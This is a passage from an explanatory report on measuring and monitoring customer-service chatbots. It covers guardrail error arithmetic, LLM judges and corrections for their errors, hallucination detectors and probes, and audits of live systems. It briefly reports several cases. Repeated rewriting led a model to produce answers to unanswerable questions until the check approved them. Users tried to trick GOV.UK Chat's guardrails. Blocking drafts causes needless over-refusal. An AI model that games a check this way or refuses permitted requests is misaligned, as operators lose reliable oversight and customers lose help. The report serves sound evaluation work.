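Soundness here is the share of all decisions that were not wrongful approvals. The logic system wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, so its soundness was 99.4%, but a check that approved nothing would score 100%. The system caught 98% of the incorrect answers but approved only 15% of the correct ones, and 5.6% of its approvals were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge with extended reasoning, approved 55% of the correct answers, and 7.3% of its approvals were wrong. The logic system's approvals were therefore only slightly more reliable, and it approved far fewer answers. It also took 5–15 seconds per answer.

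The solver's proof is reliable only if the translation is accurate. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, the document begins by saying that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. It lists exceptions later, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The automatic translation applied the opening statement without exceptions. Its rules therefore both denied and granted a refund to a passenger refused boarding, and the system rejected a correct answer as impossible.

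After staff spent several hours correcting its rules, the system approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 incorrect ones, down from two. Because the test included only 18 incorrect answers, the true rate of wrongful approval could still be as high as about 15%. Staff had also used some of the test questions while correcting the rules, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

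*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists other errors a translator can make, such as omitting a clause, adding a rule the policy doesn't support, or misstating a condition. It recommends checking before launch that at least one formal rule covers each written requirement. This check would catch a missing clause, but not a 30-day limit written in place of the policy's 14-day limit. *interwhen* (2026) has a language model prove that the checking code matches a formal specification. But a language model also writes the specification, so the proof can't rule out a misreading of the original policy. Calder Air would still need someone who knows the refund rules to compare the specification with the policy.

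### Why a good check blocks so many good answers

Suppose Calder Air's chatbot writes 10,000 answers, of which 2% are bad, and a check on the drafts has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. Those rates would be a good result for most of the guardrails above.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Good answers | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

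The check cuts the number of bad answers that reach customers from 200 to 20. But it also stops 490 good ones, so nearly three-quarters of the answers it flags are fine. In general, if π is the share of answers that are bad, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of flagged answers that are really bad is

rπ/(rπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose 200 of an airline chatbot's 10,000 answers are bad, and a check flags 90% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones. The share of flagged answers that are bad is then 0.018/(0.018 + 0.049), or 27%. It is this low because there are so many good answers that the check flags 490 of them, compared with 180 bad ones. For at least half of the flagged answers to be bad, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1.8%. If the airline improved its chatbot until only 0.5% of answers were bad, about 92% of the answers flagged by the same check would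 be good.

This is also why a benchmark score can mislead an operator. If half of the test answers were bad, this check would have an F1 of 92%. On Calder Air's traffic, it would catch the same share of bad answers and wrongly flag the same share of good ones, but its F1 would be 41%. An operator should ask a supplier for recall and the false positive rate separately, then apply them to its own estimate of how many answers are bad.

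Guardrails wrongly block more answers when they have long lists of rules. If a guardrail checks each answer against 14 rules separately, and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, it will flag 13% of good answers. Checking only the rules relevant to the question would reduce these false alarms.

At the error rates from its test, the Amazon system would hold back more than 8,300 of Calder Air's 9,800 good answers. It makes sense only where an operator can do something useful with answers that fail the check.

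### Rewriting, a second check or a handoff

The simplest response to a flagged draft is to replace it with a refusal. But the 490 customers whose answers were good would then be refused needlessly. This over-refusal could be a worse problem for the airline than the bad answers about minor matters.

Rewriting lets the model fix its draft. Hoover and colleagues gave a small model, Ministral-8B, explanations from the guardrail DynaGuard of how its drafts broke the instructions, and asked it to try again. The share of tasks on which it followed the instructions rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. Feedback from three other guardrails brought no improvement.

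An and colleagues found larger gains with policies from six businesses. The share of answers that their system approved rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of rewriting. Several rounds at 5–15 seconds each are too slow for most live chats, though they might be acceptable for email.

Rewriting can also produce a wrong answer that passes the check. In a separate experiment, An and colleagues included 14 questions whose answers weren't in the source documents. Within ten rounds, a single language model used as the check had approved answers to all 14. A panel of three models approved answers to nine, and the logic system approved an answer to one. Operators should therefore limit the number of rounds.

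A second check can release many of the good answers that the first one flags. Suppose Calder Air sends the 670 flagged drafts to another check with the same error rates, and blocks only those that both checks flag. If the two checks' mistakes were independent, the number of blocked good answers would fall from 490 to about 25. The number of bad answers reaching customers would rise from 20 to 38, because the second check would release 18 that the first had caught. Even if the second check took ten seconds, the average delay over all answers would rise by only 0.7 seconds.

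Two language models are likely to misread some of the same answers, so the real gain would be smaller. Using a different kind of check helps. For instance, if a guardrail model flags an answer about refunds, code can compare the number of days in the draft with the number in the current terms.

A handoff is safer when neither method settles the matter. Under the cost rule for handoffs, a 27% chance of error easily justifies sending a flagged refund answer to an agent, but not a flagged answer about the lounge's opening time. Sending all 670 flagged answers to staff would add a handoff for about one answer in 15. The agent should see the draft and the rule it may have broken. Most of these drafts will be fine, so agents may start to approve them without reading closely. The airline should occasionally include a known bad draft to see whether they notice.

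## How accurately automatic graders detect failures

Most published failure rates for company chatbots come from an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Operators also use judges to grade logged conversations, mainly because judges cost less than experts. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) puts an expert's review at several dollars per case in fields such as healthcare and finance, compared with cents for a judge. But a judge's mistakes can make the measured failure rate several times too high or too low.

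### Setting up a judge

A judge needs the conversation, the standard the answer should meet, evidence to check it against, and instructions on how to give its verdict. Suppose a man asks Calder Air's chatbot whether his own refund and his wife's have gone through. The judge's prompt could contain these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Conversation | The man's question and the chatbot's answer |
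| Standard | The answer must give the status of his refund and must not reveal anything about hers |
| Evidence | His booking record and the refund terms in force that day |
| Verdict | Pass or fail, with the sentence that decided it |

The evidence a grader receives limits which failures it can detect. If it receives only the passages that the chatbot's search returned, it will pass an answer that repeats outdated information from them.

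The standard should also allow for more than one good answer. Liu and colleagues' rubric for COPAL, their test of requests that involve several rules, accepts a partial answer, a clarifying question or a handoff where the rules permit it. It accepts a full refusal only if the rules leave nothing the chatbot could properly say.

To validate the judge, Calder Air would have staff label a random sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Two people should label some of the same answers so that the airline knows how often people disagree. Comparing the labels with the verdicts gives the judge's recall (the share of bad answers it catches) and its false positive rate (the share of good answers it fails). If engineers use answers where the verdicts differ from the labels to improve the judge's prompt, they need a newly labeled sample to measure the result.

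### An audit of 200 answers

Liu and colleagues compared automatic graders with human graders on 200 answers from COPAL. The human graders marked 115 as failures and 85 as good. Gemini 3 Flash graded the same answers twice, first with a contract listing what each answer had to include and avoid, then with the company's whole policy. The last column, kappa, is calculated from the published counts.

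| Judge | Failures caught | Good answers wrongly failed | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, whole policy | 26.1% | 2.4% | 56.5% | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, contract | 69.6% | 4.7% | 80.5% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.2% | 2.4% | 83.0% | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.5% | 22.4% | 81.0% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% | 11.8% | 87.0% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 44.7% | 81.0% | 0.59 |

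The judge missed nearly three-quarters of the failures when given the whole policy, so the contract made a large difference. An operator can write contracts for test questions, but not for questions customers have yet to ask. A judge of live traffic may therefore perform more like the judge given the whole policy, unless software first picks out the few rules that matter for each question.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with the contract agreed with people about equally often, but they made opposite mistakes, which an operator looking only at agreement would miss. GPT-5.5 caught every failure but also marked 38 of the 85 good answers as failures. Gemini marked only four good answers as failures but missed 35 real ones.

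The audit is fairly small, so four mistakes on 85 good answers are consistent with an underlying false positive rate of about 2% to 12%. The contracts could also contain errors. Two models approved all 120 contracts in a separate check, but one of the models was GPT-5.5, which had written the questions.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders who marked answers at random would still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa allows for this. If a is the share of answers on which two graders agree and c is the share expected by chance, then

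κ = (a − c)/(1 − c).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the COPAL audit, people marked 57.5% of the answers as failures, and Gemini with the contract marked 42%. By chance, both would fail 0.575 × 0.42 of the answers and both would pass 0.425 × 0.58, so the expected chance agreement (c) is 0.488. The observed agreement (a) was 0.805, so kappa is (0.805 − 0.488) / (1 − 0.488), or 0.62.

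Varshney and colleagues found lower agreement when they tested chatbots under sustained pressure. Their judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with two human annotators at a kappa of 0.51, while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.73. Because the judge had marked half of the sampled answers as violations, a kappa of 0.51 means it agreed with the annotators on about three answers in four.

This comparison used only 26 answers, all from GPT-4o in its hardest conversations. With so few answers, a kappa of 0.51 is consistent with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the judge may be as reliable as a person or much worse. In some of the disagreements, the judge marked a violation although the answer had little to do with the rule under test. In others, it marked one although the chatbot had given only generic or fictional information. If the judge made these mistakes throughout, the failure rates under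 pressure are somewhat too high.

Judges also do worse when the standard is vague. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 correctly predicted which of two chatbot answers people preferred only 68% of the time. Judging whether an answer follows a rule such as "be helpful" is closer to this task than judging whether it names a competitor.

### How judge errors distort a failure rate

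If θ is the true failure rate, r the judge's recall and f its false positive rate, the judge will report a rate of

p = rθ + f(1 − θ).

The first term is the failures the judge catches, and the second is the good answers it wrongly fails. The table applies the formula to three of the judges above.

| Judge | True rate 2% | True rate 10% | True rate 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, whole policy | 2.8% | 4.7% | 11.8% |
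| Gemini 3 Flash, contract | 6.0% | 11.2% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.8% | 50.2% | 66.8% |

When the true failure rate is 10%, Gemini with the contract reports about 11%, but this estimate is close mostly by luck. Out of 1,000 answers, it would catch 70 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly fail 42 good ones, so the missed failures and false alarms nearly cancel out. More than a third of the 112 answers it flagged would be fine.

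This judge's mistakes cancel out at a failure rate of about 13%. It overstates lower rates and understates higher ones. Liu and colleagues describe their judge as conservative, which is fair for COPAL, where failures are common. But on a live chatbot that fails 2% of the time, it would report three times the true rate.

Judge errors also make improvements look smaller. If Calder Air halved its failure rate from 10% to 5%, the rate measured by Gemini would fall only from 11.2% to 8.0%. The measured change equals the real change multiplied by r − f, which is 0.65 for this judge.

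### Correcting the rate

An operator that knows r and f can reverse the calculation:

θ = (p − f)/(r − f).

If GPT-5.5 gives a rate of 50.2%, the corrected rate is (50.2 − 44.7)/(100 − 44.7), or 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

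In COPAL, five judges graded all nine chatbots' answers to the same 300 questions. Their estimates of the failure rate ranged from 33% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 70% (GPT-5.5). Correcting each estimate for that judge's error rates in the audit narrows the range to 43–54%, with four of the five judges between 43% and 46%. The same correction raises COPAL's headline error rate from 33% to about 44%.

The correction becomes unreliable when recall (r) is close to the false positive rate (f). For Gemini with the whole policy, r − f is 0.24, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of about four points after correction. If r and f are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about the failure rate and the formula divides by zero.

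The rate of rare failures is hard to estimate even with a better judge. Suppose Gemini with the contract measures a 6% failure rate for Calder Air's live chatbot. With a false positive rate of 4.7%, the corrected failure rate is 2%. If the false positive rate is actually 2%, which the audit can't rule out, the corrected failure rate is about 6%. If the false positive rate is 7%, the formula gives a negative number.

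The error rates must also apply to the answers the judge is grading. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade two small models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, Mistral Large's r − f was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Applying one shared correction to both models could make the better model appear worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. To compare a new chatbot with the old one, Calder Air's staff should label answers from both.

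Chatbot rankings sometimes stay similar even when graders are poorly calibrated. In COPAL, replacing the judge moved no chatbot more than three places in the ranking of nine, although the error rates varied widely. This suggests that rankings are reliable for large differences between models but not for small ones.

### Combining a few labels with many grades

If staff have to label answers to check the judge, they could also use those labels to estimate the failure rate directly. Suppose the judge flags 11.5% of Calder Air's 10,000 logged answers, and staff label a random sample of 200 from all 10,000. The table assumes a true failure rate of 10%, a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 5%.

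| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| The 200 human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| The judge's rate, corrected with error rates from the same 200 labels | ±5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.3 points |

The corrected rate is less precise than an estimate from the labels alone, even though it draws on 10,000 grades. The 200 labels include only about 20 bad answers, so the estimate of recall is rough, and the formula magnifies the uncertainty in both error rates. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, and none would have given a more precise estimate than human labels alone. Even a judge that correctly grades 90% of good answers and 90% of bad ones improves on human labels alone only if the failure rate is between about 17% and 83%.

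Prediction-powered inference uses the grades differently. It starts from the human labels and asks whether the sample happened to contain more or fewer suspicious answers than the full log. The estimate is

θ̂ = h + λ(g_all − g_sample),

where h is the failure rate in the human labels, g_all is the judge's rate for all the answers, and g_sample is its rate for the labelled ones. The weight λ depends on how closely the grades track the labels. At 0 the formula ignores the judge, and at 1 it relies on it fully.

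Suppose staff find 21 bad answers among the 200, or 10.5%, while the judge flags 24 of the same answers, or 12%. The judge flags 11.5% of the full log, so the sample probably contained slightly more bad answers than usual. With λ at 1, the estimate is 10.5 + (11.5 − 12), or 10.0%. The best λ here is about 0.56, which gives 10.2%. That estimate is as precise as one from about 315 human labels alone.

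A poor judge widens the margin of error but doesn't bias the estimate if people label a random sample of the same traffic. Merad and colleagues tested this on 568 conversations from a safety benchmark. Their judge rated 65.5% of the conversations as risky, compared with 52.5% for experts. Prediction-powered intervals based on 100 labels still contained the true value about as often as they should, while intervals based on the judge alone almost never did.

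The number of human labels saved depends on how closely the automatic grades correlate with them. In the paper's simulations, 500 human labels combined with automatic grades were as useful as about 1,100 labels alone when the correlation was 0.9, but little more useful than 500 when it was 0.1. The usual formula for the confidence interval needs at least about 50 labels. For smaller samples, the paper recommends the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate many times on random resamples of the data.

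Reusing old labels is riskier. Suppose next month twice as many of Calder Air's answers fail, in the same ways as before, and the judge flags 18%. The rate correction gives (18 − 5)/65, or 20%, which is right. Prediction-powered inference with λ at 1 would subtract last month's gap of 1.5 points and give 16.5%. An airline that labels a fresh sample each month should use prediction-powered inference, and one that relies on old labels should use the rate correction. Neither method would work with old labels if the new failures came from an outdated page that the judge also used as evidence, because the judge's recall would have fallen.

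*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind also assume that earlier results don't affect what is labeled next. If staff start with a random sample and then focus on a subject where they found errors, they need a method that accounts for that change.

An operator can get much of the benefit without any correction formula by sorting the answers into bands by the judge's score, having people label a random sample from each band in proportion to its size, and averaging the labels. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found that with ten bands, the best fixed correction reduced the squared error by only another 1–5% in its main comparisons. Labeling a larger share of some bands than others improved the estimate in some cases but made it worse in others, because the judge gave confident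 scores to answers on which people's verdicts varied.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose Calder Air's staff read 300 randomly chosen answers and find nothing wrong. If 1% of all answers were bad, a sample of 300 would contain none of them 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The airline can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1%. At 500,000 answers a month, up to 5,000 could still be bad.

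If a sample of n answers contains no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. The limit is about 10% for 30 answers and 0.1% for 3,000. In a sample of 300, a single failure would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The total number of answers hardly affects the limit, as long as it is much larger than the number sampled.

These limits assume that the reader spots every failure. If a judge with 70% recall grades the 300 answers and flags none, the limit is about 1.4%. The limits also assume that the answers are independent. Failures tend to cluster within conversations, so five answers from each of 60 conversations are weaker evidence than 300 answers from separate conversations.

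Measuring a rate takes more labels than setting an upper limit on it. Staff need to label roughly 380 random answers to estimate a failure rate of about 10% to within three points, and about 3,500 to estimate it to within one point. Measuring recall takes even more labels. Estimating a recall of 70% to within ten points takes about 80 bad answers, and if only 2% of answers are bad, staff would have to read about 4,000 to find them. Staff can find bad answers with less reading by using test questions written to provoke failures, but the judge may catch those failures more or less often than ordinary ones.

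### Detecting hallucinations without a reference answer

Unlike a judge with a contract, a hallucination detector works without being told what the answer should contain, so an operator could run it on every live answer. Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

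One method compares the chatbot's answer with its sources. Software splits the answer into claims and finds the source passage closest to each. A small model trained on pairs of sentences then estimates the probability that the passage implies the claim. If Calder Air's page lists 14 days and the chatbot's answer is 30, the probability should be low.

Another method measures disagreement among repeated answers. The simplest version counts how many claims they share. Semantic entropy instead groups the answers by meaning and calculates

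H = −Σ p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If all five answers say 14 days, H is 0. If three say 14 and two say 30, it is 0.67, which suggests that the model is unsure.

Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, compared six detectors on 600 answers to general-knowledge and science questions:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model rates its own claims | 0.688 |
| Overlap among five repeated answers | 0.638 |
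| Comparison with sources | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy of five repeated answers | 0.527 |
| A separate model as judge | 0.510 |
| Comparison with evidence from a new search | 0.454 |

The best detector ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one only 69% of the time. Three detectors gave right answers slightly higher suspicion scores than wrong ones, and Cherif reversed their scores before comparing the detectors, which made their results look better. An operator could reverse a detector's scores this way only after checking it against labelled answers.

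The chatbots in this test were also tiny, with 1.5–3 billion parameters. They answered 93% of the questions in one dataset wrongly but only 2.5% in another, and a threshold tuned on the first dataset was almost useless on the second. The test provides little evidence about how well detectors can check a current model's answer against a company's refund page, but it does show that operators can't assume a detector will work on their own traffic. The judge's score of 0.51 is also atypical. COPAL's judge, which had a stronger model and a contract, performed at a level equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.82.

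Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) measured how often such errors go unnoticed, using about 6,100 questions about company filings, each requiring a calculation. Three models with 8–9 billion parameters each answered every question once, and Wang compared these answers with eight further attempts. When all eight agreed with the original answer, it was still wrong 15–23% of the time, depending on the model.

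Wang then tried to detect these errors from the model's internal signals. As a model writes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers for every token. Wang took the numbers from a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, averaged them over the whole answer, and trained a simple classifier called a probe to predict from the averages whether the answer was right. The table shows AUROC for the answers on which all eight attempts agreed. The middle column shows the better of two signals that are easier to get: the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and its own true-or-false verdict on its answer.

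| Model | Best signal from the model's output | Internal probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The probe was clearly better, especially when the model had read the right figures but done the wrong calculation. But in a pilot, a probe on an untrained network scored about 0.63 using only surface features of the text, so the probe's real advantage over guessing is smaller than it looks. On a second set of financial questions, the results for two of the three models were too uncertain to show that the probe was better.

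The probe is most useful for deciding which answers people should read. If reviewers checked the 20% of Qwen's answers that the probe ranked as most suspicious, they would catch 45% of its errors. They would catch 37% using the model's own verdict and 20% by picking at random. About 30% of Qwen's answers were wrong in this test, so roughly two in three of the answers reviewed using the probe would contain an error. If only 2% of Calder Air's answers were wrong and the probe worked equally well, reviewers would find an error in about one in 22 answers they read.

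Few operators could currently use such a probe. It needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that rent a model through an online service don't get. It also needs labelled answers for each new task, because a probe trained on one of two sets of financial questions lost 0.07–0.16 AUROC when tested on the other, and usually did worse than simpler signals. The Government Digital Service and NatWest, which both use other companies' models, would have to rely on judges, source checks and repeated answers unless the models' developers ran a probe for them.

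## What audits and monitoring of live chatbots show

An operator can learn how often its chatbot fails customers only by checking real conversations, because researchers choose the questions in a test. Liu and colleagues report an audit in which people labelled 1,000 exchanges from one unnamed company's live chatbots, recording whether each answer was wrong and whether the company's rules applied to the request. They marked 17.4% of the answers as wrong.

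| Rules that applied | Exchanges | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None clearly | 183 | 4 | 2.2% |
| One | 341 | 32 | 9.4% |
| Two or more | 476 | 138 | 29.0% |
| Total | 1,000 | 174 | 17.4% |

Requests that fell under several rules made up just under half of the sample but accounted for 79% of the errors. If the company cut its error rate on these requests to the rate for single-rule requests, its overall error rate would fall to about 8%.

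The audit can't show that the number of rules caused the errors, because requests that involve several rules may also be longer or depend more often on a customer's records. But COPAL's controlled test kept the company and subject the same and found an even larger gap, so the number of rules is a plausible cause. The audit also suggests that requests that involve several rules are common, at least at this company.

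If the 1,000 exchanges are a random sample, the company's true error rate is probably between 15% and 20%, but Liu and colleagues don't explain how they were chosen. They could come from a single week or product, or from conversations that staff already thought had gone badly. The company also left out some exchanges that still contained sensitive details after redaction. These probably concerned customers' own accounts, where identity checks and limits on disclosure apply, so leaving them out may have made the error rate look too low.

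### Difficult questions for three city chatbots

Outsiders can test a public chatbot without seeing its logs, as reporters did with New York's MyCity. Liu and colleagues turned three cities' published policies and instructions into rules, combined the rules as in COPAL, and sent 30 questions to each city's chatbot. The chatbots failed 44 of the 90 questions (49%). Tampa's chatbot failed 13, Denver's 15 and Seabrook's 16.

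This doesn't mean that half of the answers residents receive are wrong, because the method selects questions likely to provoke mistakes. In COPAL, this selection raised error rates about eightfold. The 90 questions also came from only 22 combinations of rules, so some of them test much the same thing. Each city was tested on 30 questions, so Tampa's result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 27% to 61% on such questions, a range too wide to rank the three cities.

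The researchers also had to guess the rules from public documents. A city may have given its chatbot different instructions, so some "failures" could be answers the city wanted. The probe does show that live chatbots mishandle composed requests, but it didn't test whether they misstate the law as MyCity did.

### A new system compared with an old one

After their financial platform launched a chatbot that selects approved answers, Wu and colleagues judged 1,508 of its sessions and 1,508 from the older retrieval system by the same standard. The new system handled 89.5% of sessions correctly and the old one 79.0%.

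Chance can't explain the gap, since the margin of error on the difference is only about 2.6 points. The bigger problem is that customers reached the two systems through separate entry points, not by random assignment. If both systems handled 95% of easy sessions and 70% of hard ones correctly, the new system would score 89.5% if 78% of its sessions were easy, and the old one would score 79% if only 36% were. The mix of questions would have to differ a great deal to explain the whole gap, but a smaller difference could easily explain part of it. Wu and colleagues therefore call the comparison descriptive.

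### A randomised comparison

Random assignment solves this problem. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes how T-Tech, a technology company, tested a support agent for its referral programme, which pays customers bonuses for inviting friends. For eight days, the company randomly assigned customers to its old scripted bot or to the new agent, which was built on a language model. The test covered about 35,000 conversations.

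Trained assessors reviewed 747 interactions without knowing which system had handled them. An error counted only if at least three of five assessors put it in the same category. The table shows their findings and figures from the company's records.

| Measure | Scripted bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Action unrelated to the customer's need | 17.1% | 1.5% |
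| Question unrelated to the customer's need | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| Advice unrelated to the customer's need | 4.4% | 6.6% |
| Conversations closed without a human | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Average satisfaction score | 4.45 | 4.38 |

The new agent was clearly better overall, but nearly all of the improvement came from fewer irrelevant actions. The scripted bot had only 20 scenarios, so it presumably put many customers in the wrong one. Irrelevant advice became slightly more common, although that difference could be due to chance. These categories mostly concern whether the chatbot addressed the right problem, so the 9.3% is not a rate of false statements.

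A separate review of 722 conversation segments found critical errors in 0.7% of them, well below the company's limit of 5%. The agent's error rate is therefore 0.7% or 9.3%, depending on which errors count. An operator that publishes a single error rate should also state which errors it includes.

After launch, assessors found errors of some kind in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations, or 12.1%, compared with 9.3% for the new agent in the experiment. This may not be a real increase. If half of the experiment's 747 interactions came from the new agent, the 9.3% is consistent with a true rate of up to about 12.5%. The mix of questions may also have changed.

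The company's results also show that a test score can differ widely from a live rate. Before launch, an LLM judge flagged hallucinations in 8.6% of the agent's answers to 500 past requests. In a live trial, assessors found unsupported claims in 0.6% of its answers. The past requests were harder because Stoianov and colleagues chose ones that the scripted bot had passed to a human. The judge also counted broken response rules as hallucinations, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

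The experiment covers one referral programme, and the agent can look up information but not change anything. The experiment also compares whole systems, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the documents the company rewrote for it.

### GOV.UK Chat

The British government has published more about testing its chatbot than most companies have about testing theirs. According to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), more than 10,000 people asked 23,838 questions in a web pilot, and staff scored 1,084 of the answers by hand. In a later pilot in the GOV.UK app, 641 people asked 2,670 questions, and staff reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope.

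The chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools score the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published government content. Many of the failures are answers that address only part of the question, so this measure is stricter than a count of false statements. The service doesn't specify which set of answers the 90% figure comes from or how much of the scoring was automated.

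The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers are accurate, about 79 in every 100 such questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none.

Some of the other published figures are less informative. The service reports that 73% of app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 survey responses it analysed in that pilot. If they come from that survey, the true share of users who found the chatbot useful could be from about 59% to 84%. The service also reports that its guardrails stopped all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into inappropriate answers, but the count would not include an attempt that succeeded without anyone recognising it.

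In May 2026, an outside group, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), asked the GOV.UK chatbot a series of common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes several of the answers. The chatbot correctly explained that £5,000 of bank interest alone doesn't require a tax return. But it said that giving a house to a sister would not lead to capital gains tax. It can, because the law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value.

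The group also asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter heating payment. The chatbot began with a firm no, although the £35,000 limit applies to total income and the question mentioned only a pension. Later in its answer, it suggested checking whether income was over the limit. LITRG found the chatbot less than 90% accurate on tax, but gives no count and calls its sample small. The official figure could still be right for all topics combined, since accuracy on tax may be lower than the average.

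### Why satisfied customers can have wrong answers

Operators often judge a chatbot by complaints, satisfaction scores and closed cases because these cost almost nothing to collect. These measures mainly detect failures that customers notice. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a gift of a house is tax-free, the customer may give it a high score and not discover the mistake until a tax bill arrives.

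Complaints can even fall while errors rise. Suppose Calder Air's chatbot gives 200 wrong answers a week and one in ten of the customers who receive them notices and complains, so the airline gets 20 complaints. A new version writes more convincingly and gives 300 wrong answers a week, but only one in 20 of those customers notices and complains, so complaints fall to 15.

T-Tech's data show that satisfaction scores can fail to reflect large changes in error rates. The share of interactions with an error fell by nearly two-thirds, yet the average score dropped slightly, possibly by chance. Only about one conversation in ten received a score. Some customers may also have been rating the person who took over from the scripted bot, since that bot handed off conversations more often.

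The share of cases closed without a human is no better as a measure of accuracy. Before the main experiment, T-Tech tried several versions of its agent with live customers. One was trained to imitate a stronger model's conversations, and another was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded claims supported by the evidence the agent had found. The two versions closed similar shares of conversations without a human, 82.2% for the first and 84.4% for the second. But when reviewers checked 800 conversations from each, they found critical errors in 3.1% of the first version's conversations and 0.9% of the second's. Unsupported claims appeared in 5.0% of the first version's answers and 0.6% of the second's.

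In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer-service workers either to handle all their chats themselves or to let an AI agent handle some routine ones under their supervision. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 680,676 chats, reports that chats were shorter with the agent and customers' ratings of the routine ones fell substantially. Customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within seven days.

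Repeat contact improved at T-Tech, but satisfaction barely changed. Alibaba's experiment found lower satisfaction and almost no change in repeat contact. It didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so the lower ratings could reflect false answers, an irritating manner or a dislike of talking to a machine.

In the Alibaba study, workers recovered well when the agent passed on a problem it couldn't solve, but less well when software escalated a chat because the customer was already frustrated. In those chats, the workers wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Wang and colleagues conclude that workers should step in earlier. The company randomised access to the agent but not the type of escalation, so some of the frustrated customers may have been harder to help.

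Low scores and repeat contacts are still useful for choosing which conversations to read. They just can't replace reading a random sample.

### A monitoring routine

An operator needs to know how often its chatbot fails, find individual failures and repair them without causing new ones. All three depend on the log. It should record the conversation, the retrieved passages, the versions of the prompt and model, and what each part of the system did. Wu and colleagues' system logs the route it chose, whether it obtained the customer's account data, which business rules matched, the search scores and the reason for the final choice. Calder Air should also record handoffs and whether the customer came back within a week.

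#### Which conversations to read

Staff should read a random sample to measure the failure rate and a targeted sample to find failures. At the error rates in the audit by Liu and colleagues, reading 100 requests that involved several rules would turn up about 29 errors, compared with 17 in 100 random requests and two in 100 requests with no clear rule. Calder Air could also target expensive subjects such as refunds, pages that have just changed, and answers that an automatic grader flags.

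The airline can't simply add the two samples together. Take the earlier example of 10,000 answers, 200 of them bad, with a check that flags 670 answers, including 180 of the bad ones. Staff read 100 flagged answers and find 27 bad, then read 200 unflagged ones and find none. That is 27 bad answers out of 300, or 9%, more than four times the true rate. The correct calculation weights each group by its share of all the answers:

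θ̂ = Σ (N_k/N)(b_k/n_k),

where group k has N_k of the N answers, and staff found b_k bad ones among the n_k they read. This gives 0.067 × 27% + 0.933 × 0%, or 1.8%, close to the true 2%. The 200 unflagged answers still matter, because without them the airline would have no idea what the check misses.

T-Tech's procedure is a good model for reviewing conversations. Before they began, the assessors trained on the subject and passed an exam with pre-marked examples. They saw conversations from different systems in mixed order, without the automatic grades. Five assessors read each conversation, and at least three agreed on the category in about 95% of cases. Five is more than most operators would need.

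#### Repairs and replay

When staff find a failure, they trace it to the last stage at which a correct answer was still possible, and repair that stage. They should also look for the same fault in other conversations. GOV.UK Chat covers hundreds of thousands of pages, so the Government Digital Service needs improvements that work across the whole site and rules out fixes aimed at particular questions.

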